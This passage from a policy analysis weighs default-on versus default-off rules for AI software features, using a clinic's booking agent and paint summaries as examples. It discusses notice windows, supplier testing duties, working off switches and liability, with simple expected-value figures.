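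The clinic may want a more precise choice than yes or no. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* suggests letting users write their own rules for when an agent has to ask permission. The clinic could let the agent propose new times but require a receptionist to approve each change. This is more flexible than one setting for every customer, but the agent has to interpret the rules correctly. If the clinic tells the agent never to move urgent appointments, the agent has to judge which ones are urgent.

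A separate prompt for the paint summaries would be a poor use of the studio's time. In the model, when the loss to each harmed organisation is only 1, an active choice is worth 0.21 less than default-on. The prompt would also make the studio more likely to ignore the next one, which could be for an agent that pays invoices.

Suppliers could reduce this burden by simplifying choices and grouping them. Carroll and colleagues describe Quick Enrollment, which let employees join a pension plan by signing a postcard with the contribution rate and investments already filled in, or by using a simplified website. It raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with an ordinary opt-in plan. They also suggest asking employees who haven't joined to decide again each year, when they choose other benefits. A software supplier could similarly list its low-risk AI features on one page at each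 renewal, when the customer is already deciding whether the product is worth the price. It should keep the booking agent off that page, because quick acceptance is a drawback if the clinic needs to test the agent first.

### Longer notice windows

With 90 days' notice instead of 15, the clinic could test the booking agent on invented patients, decide what it may change and tell staff how to report mistakes. The supplier would have to provide a way to test the agent before it goes live, or the clinic would spend most of the 90 days waiting. The supplier could also let the agent record the actions it would take without carrying them out, as Microsoft did with its login policies.

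Notice alone is weak protection against a serious loss, because the clinic that never reads the notice would still get an agent that moves its patients' appointments. Suppose, optimistically, that a longer notice window raises the share of organisations that correct a wrong setting from one in ten to one in two. With a loss of 20, default-on improves from −0.9 to −0.1, but default-off improves from 0.09 to 0.45 and still does better.

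For the paint summaries, a longer window would probably do more harm than good. With a loss of 1, the same increase in corrections raises the value of default-on from 0.81 to 0.85. If these values cover the first year, a 90-day wait would remove about a quarter of that value, or roughly 0.2, and add only 0.04. A sensible rule would let the supplier release the summaries immediately and require the 90-day wait only for changes like the booking agent.

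### Duties on suppliers that switch features on

A law could let suppliers choose defaults but give them extra duties if they switch a feature on without the customer's approval. The law could require them to test the feature for its likely uses, publish the results and keep a way to reverse its actions. Unlike the EU AI Act's main duties on providers, these duties would also cover features outside the Act's high-risk list.

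An off switch also has to work. TechTarget warns that a supplier may still send information to another company's model after a customer turns an AI feature off, and that an update may turn the feature back on. The law could require suppliers to stop the processing when a customer turns a feature off, and to keep the feature off through later updates. Some campaigners also want a right to remove the software. Neowin's *Free Software Foundation Europe pushes EU* reports that the foundation wants Google to be required to let people uninstall AI on Android.

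Liability would give suppliers a reason to choose defaults carefully. Suppose a supplier earns 0.2 per customer by switching a feature on, but must compensate customers who are harmed without having approved it. In the model, if the loss to each harmed customer is 1, the supplier expects to pay 0.09 per customer, so it still switches the feature on. If the loss is 20, it expects to pay 1.8 and leaves the feature off. Liability would therefore keep the paint summaries on and the booking agent off, without a regulator having to classify either.

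Supplier liability works only if people can trace the harm to its cause. A patient who misses an appointment because of an AI feature may blame the clinic or the post, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that it can be hard to establish which part of an agent system caused an error. Suppliers would also have to be liable to people who aren't their customers, or the patient would get no compensation. Small suppliers might be unable to pay, although requiring them to carry insurance could help.

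Suppliers could also try to escape liability by getting customers to approve everything. If one click by the practice manager transfers that liability to the clinic, the supplier has a reason to keep asking until she agrees. The law could limit repeated prompts and make an approval valid only if the supplier has shared its test results with the clinic and let the clinic try the agent. The clinic should then be responsible for how it uses the agent, and the supplier for whether the agent works as described.
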